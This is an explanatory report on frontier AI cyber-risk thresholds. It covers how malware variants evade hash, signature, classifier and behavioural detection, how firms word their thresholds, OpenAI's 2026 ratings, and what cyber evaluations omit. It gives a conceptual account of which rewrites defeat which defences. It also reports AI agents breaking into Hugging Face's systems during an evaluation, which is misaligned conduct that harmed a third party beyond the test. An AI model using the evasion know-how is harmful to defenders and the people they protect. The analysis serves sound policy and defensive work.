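# Cyber capability thresholds for AI models when attack variants are cheap to produce

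## Variants, detectors and thresholds: the basic terms

AI developers and government institutes test whether a language model can carry out a serious cyberattack or help a person do so. Several developers act on the results using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability that trigger further assessment or extra safeguards. They set these levels in advance so that they can decide to restrict a model before anyone has misused it.

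Language models are also good at rewriting code. Given one piece of malware (malicious software), a model can write many versions that look different but do the same harm. Each version is a variant, and variant generation means producing many working variants of one attack, whether with a language model or an ordinary program. This matters because defenders recognise much malware by its similarity to malware they have already seen. Some defences don't depend on similarity, and the differences between defences are easiest to see by following a single file.

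### From the inbox to the running program

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email whose attachment looks like an invoice but is a program that copies documents and sends them to a thief. The company's mail filter acts first. It can block certain types of attachment and check the sender against lists of addresses with a bad record. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends both measures in its *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013) and warns that blocking by type may also stop legitimate mail. This email comes from a new address and gets through.

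When the clerk saves the attachment, antivirus software on her computer calculates the file's hash, a short string derived from the entire contents that serves as a fingerprint, and looks it up in a list of known malware. This check takes an instant and almost never flags a harmless file. If the list has no match, the software looks for static signatures, which are patterns in a file's contents, such as a stretch of code or distinctive text, that let a defender recognise the file without running it. One signature can cover a whole family of related files if they all contain the pattern. Analysts share many of their signatures publicly, which spreads protection quickly, but attackers can read them too, as Roedig, Murphy and colleagues point out in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026).

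The next type of detector is a machine-learning classifier, a statistical model trained on large collections of harmless and malicious files that gives each new file a score. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) lists some of the inputs: the file's name and size, how random its contents look, how many sections it has, and traces of the tools that attackers use to compress or encrypt a program. Because the score depends on general resemblance, a classifier can flag a file that nobody has seen before. Microsoft's documentation for its Defender antivirus describes small models that run on the computer itself and classify files in milliseconds, and larger ones that run in the company's data centres. It also describes an emulator, which runs a suspicious file in a simulated computer to see what the program unpacks.

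A file's reputation is another kind of evidence. A security firm that monitors millions of machines knows how common a file is, and a program that has been on many of them for years is unlikely to be a new theft tool. But rarity is very weak evidence that a file is malicious. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, studied program files from 100 million computers over twelve months and found that 94% of the files appeared on only one machine. Among these, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Harmless files can be unique because some software compiles itself afresh for each computer and some installers write a licence key into the program. A variant made only for the clerk would therefore not stand out by being rare. Most malware was already one-off before language models could write it. The share of known malware files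 that appeared on a single machine rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015.

If the local checks are inconclusive, Defender can send a description of the file to Microsoft's servers and, if that is not enough, request the file itself, according to Microsoft. The servers can then run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Depending on the settings, the file stays blocked until the result arrives or can be opened in the meantime. According to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), each further layer takes longer, and the fast layers catch the vast majority of malware. A variant that gets past the fast layers therefore takes the defender more time to analyze, even if a slower layer stops it.

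If the file runs, behavioural detection takes over and tries to recognise the attack by what it does. The software monitors which files a program reads, which other programs it starts and where it connects. It can also inspect the program's memory, where code that was encrypted on the disk has to appear unencrypted. Microsoft has said that more than 500 attack techniques trigger closer analysis in its product. Companies usually buy this kind of monitoring as endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which can also stop malicious activity it finds on their computers. Behavioural detection acts late, so the program may have copied some of the documents before the software raises an alarm.

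In the last stage of defense, an analyst reads the alert, decides whether it is real, disconnects the computer from the network and cleans it up. NIST also advises companies to send copies of unknown malware to their security vendors, who can write a new signature from it. It notes that a company's own staff can sometimes write one for a network filter in minutes, hours ahead of the vendors. Analysts make enough difference that Microsoft advises customers to test its product both with and without them. A new signature will stop the same file when it reaches the next victim, but whether it stops the next variant depends on how deeply the attacker has changed the malware.

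### Three depths of change

The most superficial change alters a file's bytes without changing the program. Changing a single bit is enough to give the file a new hash. Polymorphic code changes its appearance throughout, traditionally by encrypting an unchanged core with a new key for each copy. Hashes and signatures for patterns inside the encrypted part then fail to match new copies. An emulator or a memory scan can still detect the code, because the core must be decrypted before it can run, and the decrypted core is the same in every copy.

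Metamorphic code changes more deeply, rewriting its own instructions with each copy so that no constant core remains. A language model that writes the same program again from a description has much the same effect, except that the model does the rewriting instead of the program itself. Writers often call the result "polymorphic" anyway. Microsoft's *Next-generation protection* uses the word in that broad sense when it describes most modern malware as polymorphic. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine*, draw the classical distinction in a footnote but apply "polymorphism" to everything their model produced, while conceding that some of it is closer to metamorphic code.

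Variants with new structure are a serious problem for static signatures. Roedig and colleagues had an AI coding tool write a small script that collects files and sends them away, then six more versions, with new detection rules after each one. Every version evaded all the rules that existed when the tool wrote it. The rules were narrow because the same tool had written them, and the researchers say a human analyst would probably have made them more general. Hortea and colleagues provide some support for this. They had a commercial model repeatedly write a data-stealing program, sometimes with instructions to avoid its earlier solutions. The programs' structure varied widely, but the model always joined the parts in the same way, and one signature based on that pattern matched every version. Rewriting a program can therefore get it past existing signatures, but a good analyst may still be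 able to write a new one that catches further rewrites.

The deepest of the three changes alters the attack's behaviour, so that the thief reaches the same end by different steps. Only this change directly makes behavioural detection harder. When Roedig and colleagues ran their seven scripts under monitoring, all of them opened the target folder, packed up its contents and connected to the receiving server, even though their code differed. The test favoured the defence, because its two monitoring rules named the exact folder and server address, which a real defender would seldom know. Hortea and colleagues did not test behavioural detection. The reasoning behind it is still sound, because a program that steals documents has to read them and send them somewhere, and there are fewer ways to do that than ways to write the code for it.

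| Defence | New bytes | New program structure | New attack behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Static signature | Fails if the pattern lies in the changed part | Usually fails until an analyst writes a better one | Usually fails |
| Machine-learning classifier | Mostly holds | Weakens, by an amount that varies | Weakens, by an amount that varies |
| Reputation | Has no record of the file | Has no record of the file | Has no record of the file |
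| Behavioural detection | Holds | Mostly holds | Weakens or fails |
| Human response | Holds if an alert arrives | Holds if an alert arrives | Slows, as the attack is unfamiliar |

*Summiting The Pyramid*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at the US non-profit MITRE, offers a finer scale. It builds on the "Pyramid of Pain", in which the security analyst David Bianco ranked the traces of an attack by how much it hurts an attacker to lose the use of them. The scale has five levels, from "ephemeral values" such as a hash up to traces that are core to the attack technique. The centre's *Definitions* page measures a detection rule's robustness by the time, resources and money an attacker needs to evade it. On this view, an easily produced variant is one that changes only low-level traces, and the sensible response is to detect traces at higher levels.

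### The price of a wider net

If detection higher up is harder to evade, it seems that a defender should simply do more of it, or lower the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. Harmless files stand in the way. Take a company whose systems check 10 million harmless files a day, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020), a study of malware classifiers in commercial use, gives that same rate as an example of the target that developers tune a model to meet. The detector raises 10,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 malicious files also arrive and the detector catches 900 of them, then

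share of alerts that are real = 900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%.

The detector is right about 99.9% of harmless files and 90% of malicious ones, yet more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. If the company widened it to catch 990 of the 1,000 malicious files, and it then wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the company would stop 90 more attacks a day but get 90,000 more false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

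People tend to focus on a low error rate and forget how rare their target is. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate must be. The answer depends heavily on the ratio of harmless to malicious files, which is 10,000 to 1 in the worked case. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) takes 80 to 1 as typical of files on a network, borrowing the ratio that Li and colleagues had found for files on single machines. At that ratio, the original detector would be right in about 92% of its alerts.

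Behavioural detection tends to fall at the worse end of that range, because a computer carries out far more actions than it receives new files. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected, for this reason. They preferred to have analysts sift the alerts, since a stricter model would have missed real attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense likewise finds that precision, the share of alerts that are real, is high for hashes and hard to achieve further up its pyramid. The defences that hold up best when an attacker rewrites a program are therefore also the most likely to overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

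A false alarm that blocks a file can itself do damage. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* reports 58 harmless files, most of them from two commercial financial tools, that successive versions of a classifier kept flagging as malicious. The files contained a lot of code that did many of the things malicious code does, and customers could not work without them. A defender can write exceptions for such files, but an attacker may then design malicious files to fit the exceptions, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2024) recommends tying exceptions to details that are difficult to forge. The broadest form of blocking is to allow only programs on an approved list. NIST recommends that organisations with high security needs consider this, and suggests a trial period in which the system only records what it would have blocked.

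### Uplift and repetition

Another term used for thresholds is uplift, which is how much a model improves what an attacker could do with the other resources available. A model that writes dangerous code gives little uplift to someone who could have downloaded the same code. For variants the baseline is already high, because in 2013 NIST was calling it trivial for attackers to customise malware with toolkits, many of them simple enough for unskilled people to use.

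Developers word their thresholds differently, but the thresholds mostly lean toward judging a model by the hardest attack it can manage. The detector in the worked case misses 100 of 1,000 malicious files, so its evasion rate, the share of working variants that a given detector misses, is 10%. An attacker who sends one variant has a 10% chance of getting through. If the attacker sends ten and the detector's errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sending ten takes no more skill, only more variants, which are easy to produce. But the errors may not be independent, and where one signature matches every variant, as it did for Hortea and colleagues, ten variants are no more likely to get through than one. Real cases fall somewhere between these two extremes, and where they fall determines whether a threshold built on the hardest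 single attack misses a danger that comes from repeated attempts.

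## How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

Whether a threshold covers the danger of many cheap attempts depends first on its wording. AI companies write their own thresholds in documents usually called frontier AI frameworks, which explain how they intend to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Leading developers promised to publish these frameworks when they signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

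The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six firms. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all six, so it is well placed to know what the firms mean but has little reason to criticise them. The report still lists many questions that the thresholds leave open.

### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold sets a limit on the computing power used to train a model. It is the easiest kind of threshold to apply because a developer knows the figure before running any tests. But more computing power does not always make a model more dangerous.

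A risk threshold states how much risk is unacceptable, for instance as a probability of a given amount of damage. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but to apply the threshold, a developer must predict how often attackers will misuse a model and how much harm they will do. The Frontier Model Forum considers such estimates too uncertain to use reliably. An outcome threshold describes a particular attack, such as a break-in at a large company, and the developer judges how much the model would help an attacker carry it out. The link to real harm is clear, but realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write and harder to test.

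Most firms have chosen capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The Forum presents this as a compromise, on the grounds that abilities are a better guide to risk than computing power and easier to measure than risk itself. It also suggests that developers could combine methods, using computing power to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing each of those with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially.

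A threshold based on capability rather than risk can miss how cheaply a model produces variants. Suppose two models can both turn a known data-stealing program into a working variant, one for $50 and the other for 5 cents. A threshold that refers only to the ability to write the variant treats them alike. They would differ under a risk threshold, because an attacker with $500 could send ten variants made with the more expensive model or 10,000 made with the cheaper one. A firm can also include cost or scale in a capability threshold, but it has to do so deliberately.

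### What six firms wrote

The table below condenses the wording the Forum collected in January 2026 and omits Microsoft's two lower levels. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, an exploit is the code that uses it, and a zero-day is a vulnerability the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Firm and level | What the model must do | Scale, cost or detection in the wording |
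|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material help in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Automation only |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "Extensive hard-to-detect" intrusions, as one example |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Scale of the harm |
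| Meta, three outcomes | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically; find and exploit critical zero-days automatically; cause widespread economic damage through fraud | Zero-days exploited before defenders can patch them; "scaled" fraud |
| Microsoft, High | Give a low-to-medium skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help with major vulnerabilities, or enable experts to use new strategies against hardened targets | None |
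| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Scaling |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | "Many" systems |

The firms repeatedly use two tests: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human direction. A shortage of skill limits how many people can mount a serious attack, so a model that helps non-experts could increase the number of attackers. An autonomous model could also work on many targets at once and around the clock, whereas human operators can attend to only a few at a time.

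Microsoft and Amazon focus mainly on help to a human attacker, who Amazon assumes has an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security. Meta and OpenAI focus on automation, and Anthropic's wording covers both. Apart from Microsoft's Critical level, the frameworks generally give little attention to well-funded expert attackers, although the Frontier Model Forum observes that these attackers may be capable of the greatest harm.

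Nearly every firm also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up in danger, which is understandable because nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. But an attack variant doesn't need a zero-day. A false invoice works because an accounts clerk opens it, and a new version works for the same reason. A model could be excellent at producing variants and come no closer to a threshold that depends on finding unknown flaws.

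### "Significant" help and "hardened" targets

Developers describe the help that would cross a threshold as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but do not quantify these terms. The Forum acknowledges that each developer must therefore decide how much help is acceptable, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. It suggests that the industry agree on what the terms mean.

Amazon at least gives a baseline, since it counts only help beyond what an attacker could get from public research and tools. This baseline is hard to exceed for variants because attackers already have toolkits for customising malware. A model that only produced many superficially different files might therefore add nothing material. A model that restructured a program each time for the same price would be more likely to exceed the baseline, because its variants would defeat more of the defences. Uplift therefore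 depends on the depth of the change as well as the number of variants.

"Hardened" is defined just as loosely. Meta's example of good protection is a network with fully updated software and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Neither measure recognises malware. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards for one of its coding models, uses the word more broadly. It acknowledges that the company's simulated networks do not yet represent a hardened target, which would have defences and monitoring that could disrupt the attack. On that reading, an attack on a hardened target has to get past detection software, so OpenAI's thresholds already include evasion even though the definitions never mention it.

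The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open whether uplift should be judged by what one attacker gains or by the combined effect on a large number of novices. Attack variants that are cheap to produce raise the same difficulty, because each additional attempt, like each additional novice, may matter little, while thousands of them could change the balance between attackers and defenders.

### Where scale, cost and evasion already appear

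OpenAI's High level comes closest to addressing variants. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The word "including" suggests that other ways might count. If an attacker's main bottleneck were that defenders recognised each copy of the malware, a model that removed this bottleneck would fit the opening words of the definition. In practice, OpenAI has organised its assessment around the two routes it names.

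OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI measures consistency by how reliably a model succeeds on a single try. It reasons that a model that seldom fails may evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts, and it also treats consistency as a measure of cost.

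Attackers who rely on variants can tolerate a low success rate, so a model that looked inconsistent on this measure might still be useful to them. Their failed attempts might alert the defender, which is the risk OpenAI has in mind. The size of that risk depends on whether the defender can connect files that look different, which a test of consistency doesn't measure.

OpenAI's thresholds also exclude much ordinary malware. OpenAI is concerned with sustained campaigns that could lead to espionage, disruption or large financial losses, which it distinguishes from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. It trains its models to refuse requests for working malware aimed at other people's systems, and it monitors accounts for misuse. These restrictions on use would apply to a criminal who wants a hundred versions of a simple data-stealing program,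 whatever the model's capability level.

There is a good argument for this boundary, since many models can rewrite a short malicious script, and a threshold that they all crossed would not help a developer identify which ones needed stronger protection. But the boundary is not clear-cut. OpenAI describes serious campaigns as relying on custom tools and on methods that adapt to the defence, and it counts lower costs among the ways AI can help them. Variants of the attackers' tools could help a campaign adapt by letting it continue after defenders have found the first copy.

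The other firms address these matters more briefly. Anthropic's mention of "hard-to-detect" intrusions is the only direct reference to detection among the texts in the Forum's table. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, ordinarily the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This wording could already cover repeated attempts if the firm estimated how many there would be. Under Meta's wording, a zero-day counts only if the model can exploit it before someone finds and repairs it. Similarly, an attacker using a new variant has to succeed before defenders have a signature that stops it.

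None of the thresholds in the table refers to the cost of producing a variant or the share of variants a detector misses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating five abilities as strong signs that a model may have crossed a threshold: planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking hardened targets autonomously. Evasion is not among them, although the Forum mentions staying hidden when it describes tests in simulated networks.

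### Turning a score into a warning

Firms use tests to decide whether a particular model meets a threshold defined with words such as "hardened". The Forum recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together, because no single test is likely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that the field does not yet know which combination would be enough.

Developers can connect tests to capability thresholds by fixing a score in advance and treating any model above it as possibly dangerous. OpenAI calls such scores "canary" or indicative thresholds. They are easiest to understand in biology, where OpenAI often compares its models with human experts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the indicative threshold on a test of correcting faulty laboratory instructions is 54%, equivalent to an expert at the 80th percentile, and the Astra model scored 41%. On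 a related test, the threshold is 36.4% and Astra scored 48%. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated its biological and chemical capability as High as a precaution.

Numerical thresholds like these let outsiders see how close a model came to crossing them, which a word such as "meaningful" does not. But they are less exact than they look. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability.

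A fixed score also stops being useful once every new model exceeds it. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for its High cybersecurity level, a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Developers who set thresholds by score must keep replacing their tests, and a threshold on a new test may not mark the same level of capability as the old one.

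### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI's ratings during 2026 show how a firm applies its definitions when the evidence is incomplete. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High. It cited scores on a set of hacking puzzles, which rose from 27% for its newest model in August to 76% for its newest model in November.

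On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the indicative thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, one for each of the skills OpenAI had found in past incidents. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary for the High level but not proof of it. Because it could no longer rule High out, OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution.

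However, GPT-5.3-Codex failed OpenAI's scenario for evading EDR software. Irregular, a security laboratory that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it could not solve any of the challenges in a set on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore wrote that it could not be certain the model had these abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" on the company's framework (Fortune, 2026).

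Whichever description was right, the label led OpenAI to add a monitoring system for risky conversations, keep a running assessment of each account, and require frequent users of the most sensitive functions to verify their identity. A precautionary rating inconveniences legitimate security researchers somewhat, which is one reason a firm might hesitate to lower its standard of proof any further.

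In July OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in cyber capability, from the flagship, Sol, to Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. An attacker who needs thousands of variants has good reason to use the cheapest model that can produce them, and safeguards applied only to Sol would have missed that attacker.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It cited preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion, but gave no scores. OpenAI applied the same standard of proof as in February, but this time it acted while the model was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the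 model could operate software tools.

A few days later the company launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security research. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined the flaws to escape the browser's sandbox. OpenAI rated the model High, according to NDTV, even though a zero-day attack on a major browser resembles its definition of Critical. This is probably because the definition requires exploits for "many" hardened systems "without human intervention", and people were directing the work here. OpenAI has not published a number for "many".

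By 1 September, OpenAI was relying on evidence rather than precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI believed the model met the Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold through either of two conditions, which were the same in substance as those in the Forum's January table. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second set from more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did far better on that set than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two zero-days of its own.

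Trials on real software provided more persuasive evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Unlike benchmark scores alone, these trials bear directly on the words "without human intervention".

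The meaning of "hardened" remained open to interpretation. Irregular also tested Astra and reported successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on what it called fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI published these findings alongside its own and still rated Astra Critical. Both conclusions can be right if OpenAI counts a well-defended commercial browser as hardened and Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for better-defended targets.

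The evidence on Astra also covered cost and evasion, which the Critical definition does not mention. Irregular estimated that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. Astra succeeded on 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and on 100% of the challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 72%. The comparison is rough because Irregular may have changed the challenges between the two tests. Taken at face value, the results mean OpenAI raised its rating a level because its models had become better at breaking in, with no visible improvement in avoiding detection.

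On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. NDTV reported the rating and the company's findings. Researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model had also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. These numbers are evidence that the model can help find flaws at scale, but they don't measure its ability to disguise attacks. They also don't demonstrate autonomy by themselves, because people took part.

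### Changing the framework

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would "evolve" its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite and noted that most of the framework's text dated from December 2023.

OpenAI's reasons were the early evidence about Astra and an incident in July in which its AI agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models caused this harm while being tested, before any criminal had access to them. The announcement therefore concentrated on monitoring, security and the models' behaviour during training, and did not give a new definition of High or Critical.

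OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some of the resulting procedures. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet these standards. The company can now delay a model on several grounds, including its capability rating.

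## What cyber evaluations measure and what they leave out

The evidence behind these ratings comes mainly from capture-the-flag tasks, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack safely. All of them measure whether a model reaches a goal. Most don't count the alarms it would have set off on the way, so a clumsy attack that succeeds scores the same as a stealthy one.

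### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model receives a goal and some tools, and it succeeds if it produces the flag. A computer can do the marking, so these tasks are easy to run in large numbers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

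Scores on public tasks rose even earlier. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on Cybench, a widely used set, went from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some of that rise may come from memorization, because models can encounter public puzzles and their solutions in training. Irregular keeps its own tasks private for this reason. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could not solve the hard challenges, and the best models still scored near zero on them until mid-2025. By late autumn, the best models scored about 60%. Irregular attributes the jump partly to better software around the models, such as tools that let them run commands and see the results.

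Private tasks also become less useful as models improve. AISI uses its collection to estimate how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so well that the method almost stopped working. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a length.

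### Exploit benchmarks

Exploit benchmarks use flaws in real software. The model receives a vulnerable program and succeeds if its exploit makes the program do something it should not, such as run the attacker's code. Astra has reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, and OpenAI's replacement set contains 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Other exploit benchmarks still leave room for improvement. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

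Irregular's FrontierCyber gives a model current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with their normal protections in place. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Every solved challenge is a break-in to a product people use, so the results are easier to connect with real harm than a score on puzzles.

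These tests can also show how fast a model works. In a case from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a software project's developers had merged a security fix 55 minutes before the test began. Sol noticed the fix, worked out what it repaired, and completed an attack on the unrepaired version five hours after the merge. Users received the fix four days later.

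Exploit benchmarks don't measure how much detectable activity an attacker generates while searching. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview did worse without access to a running system than without the source code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). Evidently the model relies heavily on trying things and observing the results. In a benchmark, a failed attempt only gives the model information, but on a company's network, monitoring software may also record it.

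### Cyber ranges

Real attacks take many steps, and a model that can perform each step may still fail to link them into a complete attack. Cyber ranges test the whole sequence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Testers record how many steps a model completes and whether it finishes the attack.

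Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

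Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts according to OpenAI's system card, and in three of ten according to AISI's later post. These results are therefore firmer evidence that GPT-5.5 can finish it than of how often it does.

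AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models are not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI repeated this caveat when it later compared openly available models with the most advanced ones. It says it is adding active defences.

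The ranges also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. In the example, the accounts clerk has already opened the false invoice when the test starts, and the mail filter, signatures and classifier have failed to stop it. Much of a new variant's advantage comes from getting past those defences. A model would therefore gain little in AISI's ranges from being excellent at producing variants, and might still finish if it could not produce one.

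OpenAI runs its own cyber ranges and uses a more lenient rule, under which a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. A model that succeeds in a scenario only 5% of the time would have a 56% chance of passing it, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56. The rule makes sense for finding the limit of a model's ability, but it is suitable for forecasting real attacks only if the attacker can fail 15 times and keep trying.

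### Trials with people

All these tests examine a model working alone, whereas uplift concerns what a person can do with it. In an uplift trial, some participants attempt an attack task with the model and others attempt it without, and researchers compare how many finish and how quickly. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists such studies among the main ways to evaluate cyber risk. A trial can saturate if everyone with the model finishes, but comparing the two groups still shows how much of that success is due to the model.

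Developers often rely on expert judgement instead. Irregular inferred from GPT-5.5's performance on its challenges that the model would give significant uplift to a novice or moderately skilled attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had specialists probe the model and saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. Asking experts is quicker than running a trial, but they may misjudge where a novice would get stuck. Expert judgement is also a poor way to determine how much a model helps someone who already has a malware toolkit.

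### What an alert costs the attacker

The lack of a penalty for triggering alerts matters more when an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, as in Mythos Preview's first result on "The Last Ones", and failures don't affect later attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Now suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of ending the campaign, because the defender sees an alert, removes the attacker and closes the way in. An attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but leaves the attacker free to start again. If P is the chance of eventual success with unlimited attempts, then

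P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, P is 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%. An attacker with unlimited attempts and this penalty for failure would succeed less often than one with five attempts and no penalty.

| Success chance per attempt | Five attempts, no penalty | Unlimited attempts, d = 0.01 | Unlimited attempts, d = 0.1 | Unlimited attempts, d = 0.5 |
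|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 30% | 83% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 60% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 75% |

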